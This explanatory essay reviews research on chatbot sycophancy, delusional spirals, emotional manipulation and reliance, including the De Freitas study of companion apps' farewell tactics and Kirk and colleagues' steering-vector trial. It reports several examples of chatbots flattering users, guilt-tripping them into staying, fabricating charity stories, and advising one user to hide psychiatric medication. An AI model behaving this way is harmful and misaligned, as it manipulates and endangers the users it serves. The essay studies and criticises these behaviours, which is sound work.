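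*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined more people, all of whom had reported psychological harm. It covered 391,562 messages from 19 users, many of them from a support group. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately with human ones. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Without logs from people who came to no harm, we can't tell whether 80% is unusual. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no delusions, so we can't use their study to estimate how often chatbot use leads to delusions.

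Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These patients were not self-selected volunteers, but the notes contain only what psychiatrists happened to ask about and write down. The review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes an expert letter and another review among its numbered "cases", so its case total is not a count of patients.

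A competing explanation is that illness drives the chatbot use. Mania makes people talkative, sleepless and full of plans, and a chatbot is available all night. Someone in that state would produce long logs full of grandiose ideas even if the replies had no effect. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania don't indicate whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. The viewpoint article *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label, not a diagnosis, and makes no causal claim.

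Some cases are harder to explain this way. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Still, people with no such history can have a first episode of psychosis, and Torres was also taking ketamine and increased his intake on the chatbot's advice.

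*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. This seems the most plausible reading of the cases, though the paper calls it provisional. A chatbot could do serious harm even if the illness came first, for example by talking a patient out of treatment. To measure the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to compare similar patients who did and did not use one.

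### The case for encouragement

People who expect to succeed may work harder and persist longer, which can help them succeed. A chatbot that gave only the odds might therefore discourage someone who would otherwise have succeeded.

*Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) develops this argument in a mathematical model. Entrepreneurs keep changing a project and can always return to the best version they have found. On average, the changes make the project neither better nor worse, but each entrepreneur believes hers will tend to improve it. She gives up when the current version falls too far below the best one. Optimism makes her tolerate a larger fall, so she searches longer and finds something better. Overconfidence therefore raises output, but it also increases inequality, because the most successful entrepreneurs gain the most.

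A simplified version, without competition between entrepreneurs, shows how much this costs her. If she tolerates a fall of d, the best version she finds is worth d on average, but her expected search costs grow with d². Suppose a realistic entrepreneur does best by tolerating a fall of 10. On average, she finds something worth 10 and spends 5 on the search, so she keeps 5. An optimist who tolerates a fall of 20 finds something worth 20 on average, but spends all 20 on the search. Society may still benefit if other people can use her discovery.

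Howes and colleagues also compared countries and found more entrepreneurship where more people said they were able to start a business. But this is a correlation, and it concerns starting businesses rather than succeeding at them. The model also assumes that optimists search for longer, but an exam candidate who feels sure of passing may not keep studying.

In the bicycle shop example, the extra effort has to raise the man's chance of success enough to turn an expected loss into an expected gain. If encouragement makes him work harder and raises his real chance from 10% to 14%, he still faces an expected loss of 15,000. If it raises his chance from 17% to 22%, an expected loss of 7,500 becomes an expected gain of 5,000, and the encouragement has helped him even if he wrongly believes his chance is 40%.

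The defence holds best when effort affects the outcome, the person can recover from failure, and they will learn the result in time to change course. The exam candidate meets these conditions fairly well. Studying raises her chance of passing, she can pay a fee and study for some more evenings to try again, and she will have her result in June. The defence fails for a patient who gives up an effective treatment because a chatbot is enthusiastic about a useless one, since confidence won't make the useless one work and the harm from the delay may be irreversible. Even with the exam candidate, the chatbot doesn't have to promise a pass. "You can learn the tax paper, so let's start with the questions you got wrong" encourages her to work without overstating her chances.

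## Text that uses emotion to hold or steer users

Flattery distorts what people believe about themselves. Emotional text can also affect what they do, such as whether they close an app or give money to a charity. Much of this influence is harmless, but some is manipulative, and philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation.

### Accounts of manipulation

Suppose a widower tells a chatbot late at night that the house is too quiet, and it replies, "I'm so sorry. After forty years together, of course the evenings are the hardest." Now suppose a woman tells her companion app, whose chatbot is sold as a friend, partner or confidant, that she is going to bed, and it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The second reply comes from a real companion app. Most people would call the first reply kind and the second manipulative, and a good account of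 manipulation should explain why.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a family of accounts in which manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers neither reply, because the woman understands the plea and can decide to ignore it. If "bypassing reason" means any influence other than giving reasons, it covers both, since the reply to the widower is meant to soothe him, not to convince him of anything. Massimo Renzo's newer version is better. In his view, manipulation uses people's ability to respond to reasons against them. The plea gives the woman a bad reason to stay up, because there is no good evidence that the chatbot will suffer if she sleeps. The comforting reply doesn't give the widower a bad reason to do anything.

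Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The plea doesn't fit this definition because it is completely open, like most nagging and guilt trips. The comfort comes closer to fitting it, since the widower may not notice why the reply soothed him. Other philosophers require only that the intention be hidden. By that standard, the plea is manipulation if the company wants more of the woman's time and presents this aim as a chatbot's loneliness.

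Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that manipulators deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. The plea arguably does both. The widower is probably more vulnerable than the woman, but the reply doesn't use his grief to get anything from him. It would if it added, "Your children won't understand this the way I do." It is hard to say what counts as a weakness, since wanting to look after someone who needs you is usually a good trait.

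Robert Noggle avoids this problem by asking whether the influence is meant to produce a faulty belief, desire or emotion. An emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation, so guilt about leaving a chatbot is faulty but sorrow about a dead wife is not. His account explains the two replies best, although it doesn't easily account for plain nagging, which can wear people down without misleading them.

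### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Many of these accounts assume that a manipulator has intentions, and a chatbot may have none in the ordinary sense. If a company's software tests hundreds of replies to users' goodbyes and keeps the ones that hold users longest, it might settle on a guilt trip that nobody at the company wrote or wanted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm and several possible answers. We could say that manipulation needs no intention, that the algorithm only does something resembling manipulation, or that the manipulation traces back to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

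Some researchers replace intention with a test of the system's behaviour. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), use a definition under which a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from a single remark that happens to cause guilt. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly considers whether a system reliably acts on an incentive to manipulate, without making any claim about its mind. It also cites the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that even human manipulators need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) adds that the incentive and the intention can come from the designer.

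The most sensible answer seems to be yes, because the guilt trip affects the woman in the same way whether a person wrote it or software selected it. Blame is a separate matter. A company that rewards its chatbot for the time users spend with it, and never checks how the chatbot keeps them there, is reckless in Baron's sense. It is less to blame if it looked for such effects and missed them.

### What happens when users say goodbye

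Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues found that about 11% to 20% of users, depending on the data set, explicitly said goodbye to a chatbot when leaving, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). On some apps, over half did so after longer conversations. A goodbye gives an app that makes money from engagement one last chance to keep the user.

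To find out how apps use this chance, the researchers collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six apps. GPT wrote the user's side of each short chat in place of real users, and after four replies from the app's chatbot, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the replies reflect how the apps respond to someone new.

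Two people sorted the replies and found six tactics, which some replies combined. Of the replies that used any tactic, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 20% pressed the user with questions. In 16%, the chatbot hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie. In 13%, it described holding the user back, for instance by grabbing their arm, and in 3% it ignored the goodbye.

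The tactics appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellbeing, used none. De Freitas and colleagues report an overall figure of 37%, which is the average for the other five apps. With Flourish included, the average is 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can operate without these tactics, but one app isn't enough to establish that its focus on wellbeing is the reason.

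On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters. Some users may deliberately choose a possessive or melodramatic character, and may see a character grabbing their arm as part of the story. The 37% therefore probably includes some replies that users would have welcomed.

### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with 3,458 US adults in total, although their summary gives 3,300. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The researchers then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics. Participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange on an imaginary app and rated their reactions on 100-point scales. The table combines average results from these two experiments.

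| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
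| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, adding about three messages and 82 seconds. The researchers' headline figure of "up to 14x" more engagement comes from its effect on messages, and is so high because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral farewell. Part of the effect is normal in any conversation, since "one more thing" invites an answer more than "Goodbye and take care" does.

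Participants had also said goodbye because they were told to, so they may have been in no hurry to leave. People who need to be somewhere else might be harder to keep in a conversation, and lonely users with months of history on an app might be easier.

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable it had seemed to continue. The researchers tested statistically which of these ratings explained the extra chatting. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of "one more thing", because people had to stay to find out what the thing was. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time. Angry people tended to send a brief protest, such as "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", and then leave.

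Enjoyment explained none of the effects. If people had stayed for fun, the tactics might have been giving them something they wanted.

But curiosity and anger don't seem to be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, which used only the "one more thing" reply, curiosity accounted for just 6 or 7 extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages. Politeness may have contributed too. In the first experiment, the researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and classed 43% of people's responses as polite. One participant offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" after Jessie had grabbed their arm. Three quarters of the people in these conversations said again that they were leaving.

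In the second experiment, the promise worked equally well after chats of 5 and 15 minutes, so its effect evidently doesn't depend on an emotional bond.

### What the tactics cost companies

Messages in which the AI grabbed the user's arm or made a needy plea raised people's intention to stop using the app by 28 and 24 points, respectively, and made more people think the company deserved to be sued. Promising "one more thing" did not significantly worsen any measure. A company that cares only about engagement and its reputation would therefore choose that promise, which also keeps people on the app longest.

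De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. In the third experiment, though, readers rated all five tactics, including "one more thing", as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they apparently noticed something but didn't hold it against the company. The experiment did not measure trust directly, and what people say about an imaginary app may differ from what they do with one they have used for a year. The neutral reply was also a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some readers off and made the milder tactics look better.

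### Designs that imitate a relationship

This kind of pressure isn't limited to farewells. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines these patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Its examples come from interviews and diaries of people with AI partners, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations on Character.ai.

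Researchers describe seven ways chatbots use emotion to hold or steer users: baiting them into arguments, isolating them from other people, faking intimacy, repeatedly prolonging the conversation, asking to be cared for, validating them excessively, and making them doubt their own judgement. To fake intimacy, for example, a chatbot may treat an ordinary remark as a brave confession and then assure the user that it can be trusted with such secrets.

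The commercial motive is clearest when chatbots argue with users. One user complained that "when we argue, the free conversation limit gets used up really quickly", after which the app asks for payment. For other patterns, Hiniker and colleagues mostly describe how a company could make money rather than give evidence that one does. A Character.ai chatbot suggested that a user hide her psychiatric medication and pretend to her parents that she had taken it. This is dangerous, but it is hard to see how the company would profit from it. When a chatbot offers more potato recipes after giving one, some users will want them.

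In the 15-minute experiment, guilt explained none of the extra chatting with Jessie, whom participants had only just met. But in the interviews, one person whose AI partner often says things like "Don't abandon me" reported feeling bad when she presses the button that replaces such a message with a new one. Guilt may not have much effect until the user has a relationship with the AI. Hiniker and colleagues collected examples without counting them, so their work can't show how common this is.

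The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, has published a broader list of 37 manipulative designs that apply to chatbots. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* (2026), the companion app Cute AI gives departing users a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The list also covers general chatbots. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it added a pop-up that suggests taking a break. The Center objects that the pop-up offers only "keep chatting" and "this was helpful", with no option for people who want to stop for another reason. According to the Social Science Research Council, the list is based on a review of earlier research, so it shows which designs are possible in chatbots, not how often people encounter them.

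### A chatbot that raises money

Emotional text can also steer people towards a particular choice. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 people in the EU and UK talk for three minutes with a chatbot that collected money for an invented wildlife charity. Each of the chatbot's eight versions was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The pessimistic ones dwelt on loss and death and never mentioned hope. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

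Talking to a pessimistic version of the chatbot put people in a worse mood and made them feel less in control. They also rated it as less trustworthy and less competent. Rational versions seemed more competent than emotional ones.

Donations, however, did not differ significantly between the eight versions (p = 0.07). People gave very slightly more to the pessimistic versions than to the optimistic ones, but the difference was only borderline significant. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve their bad mood. That is possible, but across all participants, those in a better mood gave more.

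The results are weak evidence about authority because many people didn't recognise it. In a separate check, fewer than a quarter of those who talked to an optimistic, submissive chatbot identified it as submissive. The money was also virtual, so participants gave up no real money by being generous.

The chatbot's style made no clear difference to donations, but people who felt more empathy for the cause gave more, at €1.89 for each extra point of empathy. Both can be true. For example, half the people who talk to each version might love animals, score 5 for empathy and give €8, while the other half score 3 and give €4. Every version would then raise an average of €6 per person, and each extra point of empathy would still go with €2 more. In this example, the correlation comes from differences between people that existed before the chat.

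This explanation fits the data, since empathy did not differ significantly between the eight versions either. Participants also rated their empathy after donating, and someone who has just given €8 may report more sympathy as a result. Genç and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's style influences decisions indirectly through feelings, but the correlation doesn't establish this. In Powdthavee and colleagues' experiment, letters from 2050 increased empathy but hardly changed donations.

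The experiment also shows that attempts at manipulation can fail. The researchers told every version to make up realistic data and stories, which is deception whether or not it raises money.

### Telling comfort from manipulation

One way to separate the two is to ask whose goal the text serves. The widower wanted comfort and got it, while the woman wanted to sleep and the chatbot's reply worked against that. A company may benefit from comforting the widower without manipulating him, for example if he renews his subscription. But text that serves the user's goal can still be manipulative. If a study app told the exam candidate that it would be heartbroken if she skipped the tax paper tonight, the guilt might help her pass, which she wants, but the app would still be using a false reason to make her work.

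It also helps to imagine the company disclosing why the text is there. The woman would be annoyed to read, "We included this sentence because it keeps people chatting for longer." The widower would probably not mind reading, "We included this sentence because people often feel better when someone acknowledges their loss." The test is whether users would accept the influence once they knew about it, not whether it would stop working. Michal Luria, who helped compile the list of 37 designs, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond. When Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues warned people about a flattering chatbot, the warning did not significantly change its influence.

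Finally, we can ask whether users later endorse the influence. None of these experiments tested this, since De Freitas and colleagues questioned people within minutes and Genç and colleagues did so in the same session. Later approval can also mislead. One woman whom Hiniker and colleagues interviewed had told her AI boyfriend that she gives up on things easily. It replied that giving up is a way of taking responsibility for herself, and she now regards backing down as "a really smart thing to do". The influence itself may have produced her approval. Her approval would be better evidence if she still felt the same after discussing it with a friend who had seen how giving up had hurt her.

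## How emotional reliance grows over weeks

If a conversation with a chatbot made someone feel better, they have a reason to open the app the next time they are upset, even if the chatbot doesn't use guilt to bring them back.

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who used ChatGPT, Claude or similar chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants wrote diary entries after such conversations, 92 in total. They also gave interviews, and 22 shared transcripts of their chats.

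Nearly all participants (22 of 24) said they turned to the chatbot when they were anxious about exams, in conflict with someone or stuck on a task, and came away calmer, lighter or more motivated. People tend to repeat whatever makes an unpleasant feeling go away, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. With enough repetition, the habit takes little thought. One participant said that after six months, starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically".

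People can get into the habit of returning to a chatbot whenever they're upset, even if it isn't what makes them feel better. Upset people tend to calm down anyway, but when they calm down while using the chatbot, they give it the credit.

Few of these users started out looking for a confidant. Nine had begun with other tasks and drifted into emotional topics, one of them "accidentally". Seventeen had since learned to shape the replies with instructions and feedback. This probably makes it harder to switch, because a friend or a rival app doesn't come with those adjustments. Eleven described a daily habit or a sense of closeness.

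The chatbots' language may have contributed to this reliance. In the transcripts, chatbots complimented or encouraged 16 participants and repeatedly reminded 12 that the chatbot was available, with lines such as "I'll always be here for you whenever you want to chat". These reminders are gentler than the tactics companion apps use when users say goodbye, but they are also invitations to return.

Volpato and colleagues recruited only frequent users, which excluded people who had tried a chatbot and lost interest. Their study therefore describes how reliance develops but not how often. Half of the participants worried about flattery, dependence or isolation, and one called instant feedback without judgement "sort of addicting".

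### Varying how friendly the chatbot is

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot presents itself as a social partner, which they call relationship-seeking, to test whether this behaviour contributes to reliance. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows interest in a bond with the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal.

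The researchers could have instructed a chatbot to be friendly, but participants might have undone this by asking it to behave differently. They used steering instead, which acts directly on the model's internal numbers. Several language models wrote thousands of example conversations, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply. From these, the researchers trained a list of numbers called a steering vector, v. Adding it to the internal state of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, made the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it made the other reply more likely. During a conversation, the software calculates:

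steered state = original state + λ × v

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how relationship-seeking the model is. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is most relationship-seeking at +1, and is coldest at −1. The trials also used −0.5 and +0.5.

A test with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering strength, λ, rose, while its replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked for a different style, the model's relationship-seeking score at the strongest settings moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The scores of models that had only been given instructions fell by about 4 points.

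The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its average score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but people with a friendlier model probably also got more agreement from it, so we can't tell whether they responded to the friendliness or the agreement.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five values of λ. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% took part to the end. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again roughly a month later.

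### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking (the pleasure something gives) from wanting (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but they can separate, as when a smoker still craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them. Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of this separation.

After every conversation, people rated their liking for the model by scoring how engaging and likeable it was from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking models (both positive values of λ) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (both negative values). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people warming to the relationship-avoiding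 models, and the rest came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking ones.

People did not find the relationship-seeking models more helpful, in the first week or later. Appeal ratings peaked near λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because a machine that claims a rich emotional life puts people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, so commercial chatbots were approaching the level that people found most appealing.

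These results support the earlier worry about preference training, in which raters judge replies within minutes. A company that relied on first-session ratings would see an 11-point advantage for relationship-seeking, nearly three times the advantage that remains after a month.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table shows this and several related measures, averaged over the trial or taken at its end.

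| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Sees the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Is sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relies on the AI between sessions | +2.7 |
| Is comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

Separation distress rose by 1.92 points per week across all the models, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting the AI had separated from liking it.

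The rise in separation distress may partly reflect the study ending, since most of it came in the last week, when the conversations were about to stop for good. People may also have been sorry to lose a paid daily activity, since 93% said they had enjoyed the study. But these explanations apply to all participants, so they don't easily account for the 6-point difference between friendly and cold models.

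Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested their behaviour. They told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. The pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. After the month, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were 2.02 times as high as after a single conversation. The paper describes people as "twice as likely" to say goodbye, but an odds ratio of 2.02 implies a rise from about 28% to 44%, or 1.6 times. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly on average between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. People said goodbye unusually often to the coldest model too, and 15.8% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards.

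Reliance depended more on what people talked about than on how friendly the model was. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some gap is inevitable because the reliance questions covered discussing problems with the AI and acting on its advice, and a debate about UK policy offers little advice to act on.

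Most people noticed when the model remembered them, but its memory hardly changed how much they liked it or how their wellbeing developed. Friendliness may give people the impression that the model knows them, even without memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did.

### What the dependency figure measures

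Averages can hide a minority who are affected much more strongly, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants, and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers call decoupled dependency.

They expressed the effect of the AI's behaviour on this pattern as a number needed to harm, which epidemiologists use to describe how many people must be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be affected:

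number needed to harm = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk in the comparison group)

The study found a number needed to harm of 11 when it compared people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model to people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. That is about 91 extra cases per 1,000 people. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.70, this fits rates of roughly 27% in the first group and 18% in the second. For friendliness alone or personal topics alone, the number needed to harm was 23, or about 43 extra cases per 1,000.

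"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. They counted people whose liking for the AI fell while their sadness at the end of the week rose, whether or not those people had a diagnosis or even a complaint. Someone whose liking slipped from 80 to 78 while their sadness rose from 20 to 24 would count, but someone whose sadness rose from 60 to 85 would not if they also liked the AI slightly more.

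People's liking for friendly models also had more room to fall because it started so high. Wanting rose for 68% of all participants, so whether a person counted as a case often depended on whether their liking fell. A relationship-seeking model could therefore produce more cases just because its novelty wore off. The figure is a reason to follow such people for longer, but it doesn't mean that 91 in 1,000 will develop a problem.

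### A small lift in mood and no gain in wellbeing

Everyone in the same trial talked to an AI, so it provides a rare estimate of how an AI's friendliness affects mood. People felt 2.5 points more positive with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. Heffner and colleagues estimated a much larger gap of 18 points for the saddest topic, but their comparison group wrote in a journal instead of talking to an AI.

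The mood benefit of the relationship-seeking models shrank by 0.12 points per session, compared with a non-significant 0.04 for the relationship-avoiding models. If both trends were steady, the gap between the two benefits would have narrowed from about 3.3 points to 1.8 over the month.

Before and after the month, participants also completed scales of depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial was large enough to rule out even a small benefit or harm. For social health the estimate was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

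These figures compare two kinds of chatbot, so they don't show whether a month of chatting helped at all. To test that, Kirk and colleagues compared people in the month-long trial with people who had only one conversation. Those who discussed personal matters every weekday ended up with about the same emotional health as those who had done so once. Those who discussed policy every weekday did slightly better than those who had done so once, by 0.09 standard deviations.

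The printed confidence interval for that last figure, 0.08 to 0.25, looks wrong. In this kind of analysis the estimate should be in the middle of the interval, but the middle is 0.165 and the estimate is 0.09. The estimate is probably correct and the interval misprinted, because it fits another result from the month-long trial. People who talked about policy scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on emotional health than people who talked about personal matters. Advantages of 0.09 for one group and 0.01 for the other give a similar gap of 0.08, whereas 0.165 and 0.01 would give a gap of 0.155.

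The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty, so something other than the number of conversations may explain the advantage. They suggest that the time spent on daily talks about personal problems might have done more good elsewhere. People may also dwell on their problems if they have to find one to discuss every weekday. The trial used a general-purpose model from 2024, and chatbots built to provide therapy may do better.

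### Heavy users and loneliness

Kirk and colleagues fixed the length of the conversations, but outside a trial, people decide how much to chat. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that examined this. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI required 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

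None of these assignments significantly affected the main outcomes, which were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were assigned to.

Longer chats may be correlated with loneliness because they crowd out time with other people, or because lonely people chat for longer. A widower who finds the evenings too quiet will probably talk to ChatGPT more than a participant with three children at home, and will probably be lonelier at the end of the month even if every conversation did him good. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it doesn't account for someone who may begin to chat more because their life takes a bad turn in the second week.

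A longer study has the same difficulty. According to 404 Media, researchers checked in with more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use were lonelier.

The MIT and OpenAI trial also had no group without a chatbot. If loneliness had fallen equally in all nine combinations of voice and topic, the cause could have been ChatGPT, the season, or answering the same questions twice.

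Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

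Emotional reliance doesn't explain this well, because 84% of participants said they used AI mostly for productivity. Participants wrote that without AI, they had asked other people for help with tasks. A student who can't ask ChatGPT about an essay may ask a classmate, and they may end up having lunch together. But participants also knew they were giving up AI, so some may have expected to become more sociable or tried to.

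A much larger experiment had a similar result. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier, even if they enjoy it. Both results fit displacement better than the idea that warm replies are harmful in themselves.

### Who people turn to next time

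Reliance also depends on whom people choose to talk to the next time they are upset. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

The conversation affected which partner people said they would choose next time, regardless of which one they had originally wanted. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

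Most of the difference between the groups came from people who talked to a human and found that they would do it again. In the stranger group, the share choosing AI fell by about 17 points, from 62.2% to 45.5%. In the AI group, 67.7% had already chosen AI before the five-minute chat, and that share rose by only about 2 points.

One reason may be that the strangers were less judgemental than people had feared. People rated them 1.23 points higher for being non-judgemental after the chat than before it, but did not find them more emotionally supportive than expected. Fear of judgement was one of the two strongest predictors of whether people had chosen AI. Someone who avoids people for this reason and talks to a chatbot every evening has no chance to find out that the fear was exaggerated.

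Shi and colleagues analysed the MIT and OpenAI trial to test whether preferences shift over a longer period. Their results come from the same 981 people as Fang and colleagues', so the two papers are not independent evidence. The share of people who said they would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% at the start to 31.9% after 28 days, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because people answered separately about AI and humans.

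| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, start to end | Would choose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The impersonal group makes this result convincing. Its members also used ChatGPT every day, so if growing publicity about AI or familiarity with the app had caused the change, their preferences should have shifted too. The groups differed somewhat at the start, but the researchers adjusted for this.

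The free-choice group shifted almost as much as the personal group, although emotional support made up less than 10% of its conversations and 43% of the personal group's. A few personal conversations among many about recipes and emails may be enough to cause this shift. Participants in the diary study said they had begun in a similar way.

Across all groups, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were more likely to prefer AI at the end. People who shared more problems were also more likely to prefer it. Because a user who shares problems will receive more sympathy, this analysis can't show that the sympathetic replies changed anyone's preference.

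The sample probably overrepresents people who liked talking to the chatbot. The researchers excluded 61% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many for missing sessions or surveys, and people who found daily chats with ChatGPT pointless would have been more likely to skip them. Participants also reported only what they would choose, and someone who ticks "AI" on a survey may still turn to a person.

Fang and colleagues found that the assigned topic had no significant effect on loneliness or socialising, while Shi and colleagues found that it did affect preferences. Both findings can be true of the same people, because their preferences may change before their behaviour does, or they may add an occasional chat with an AI without replacing anyone.

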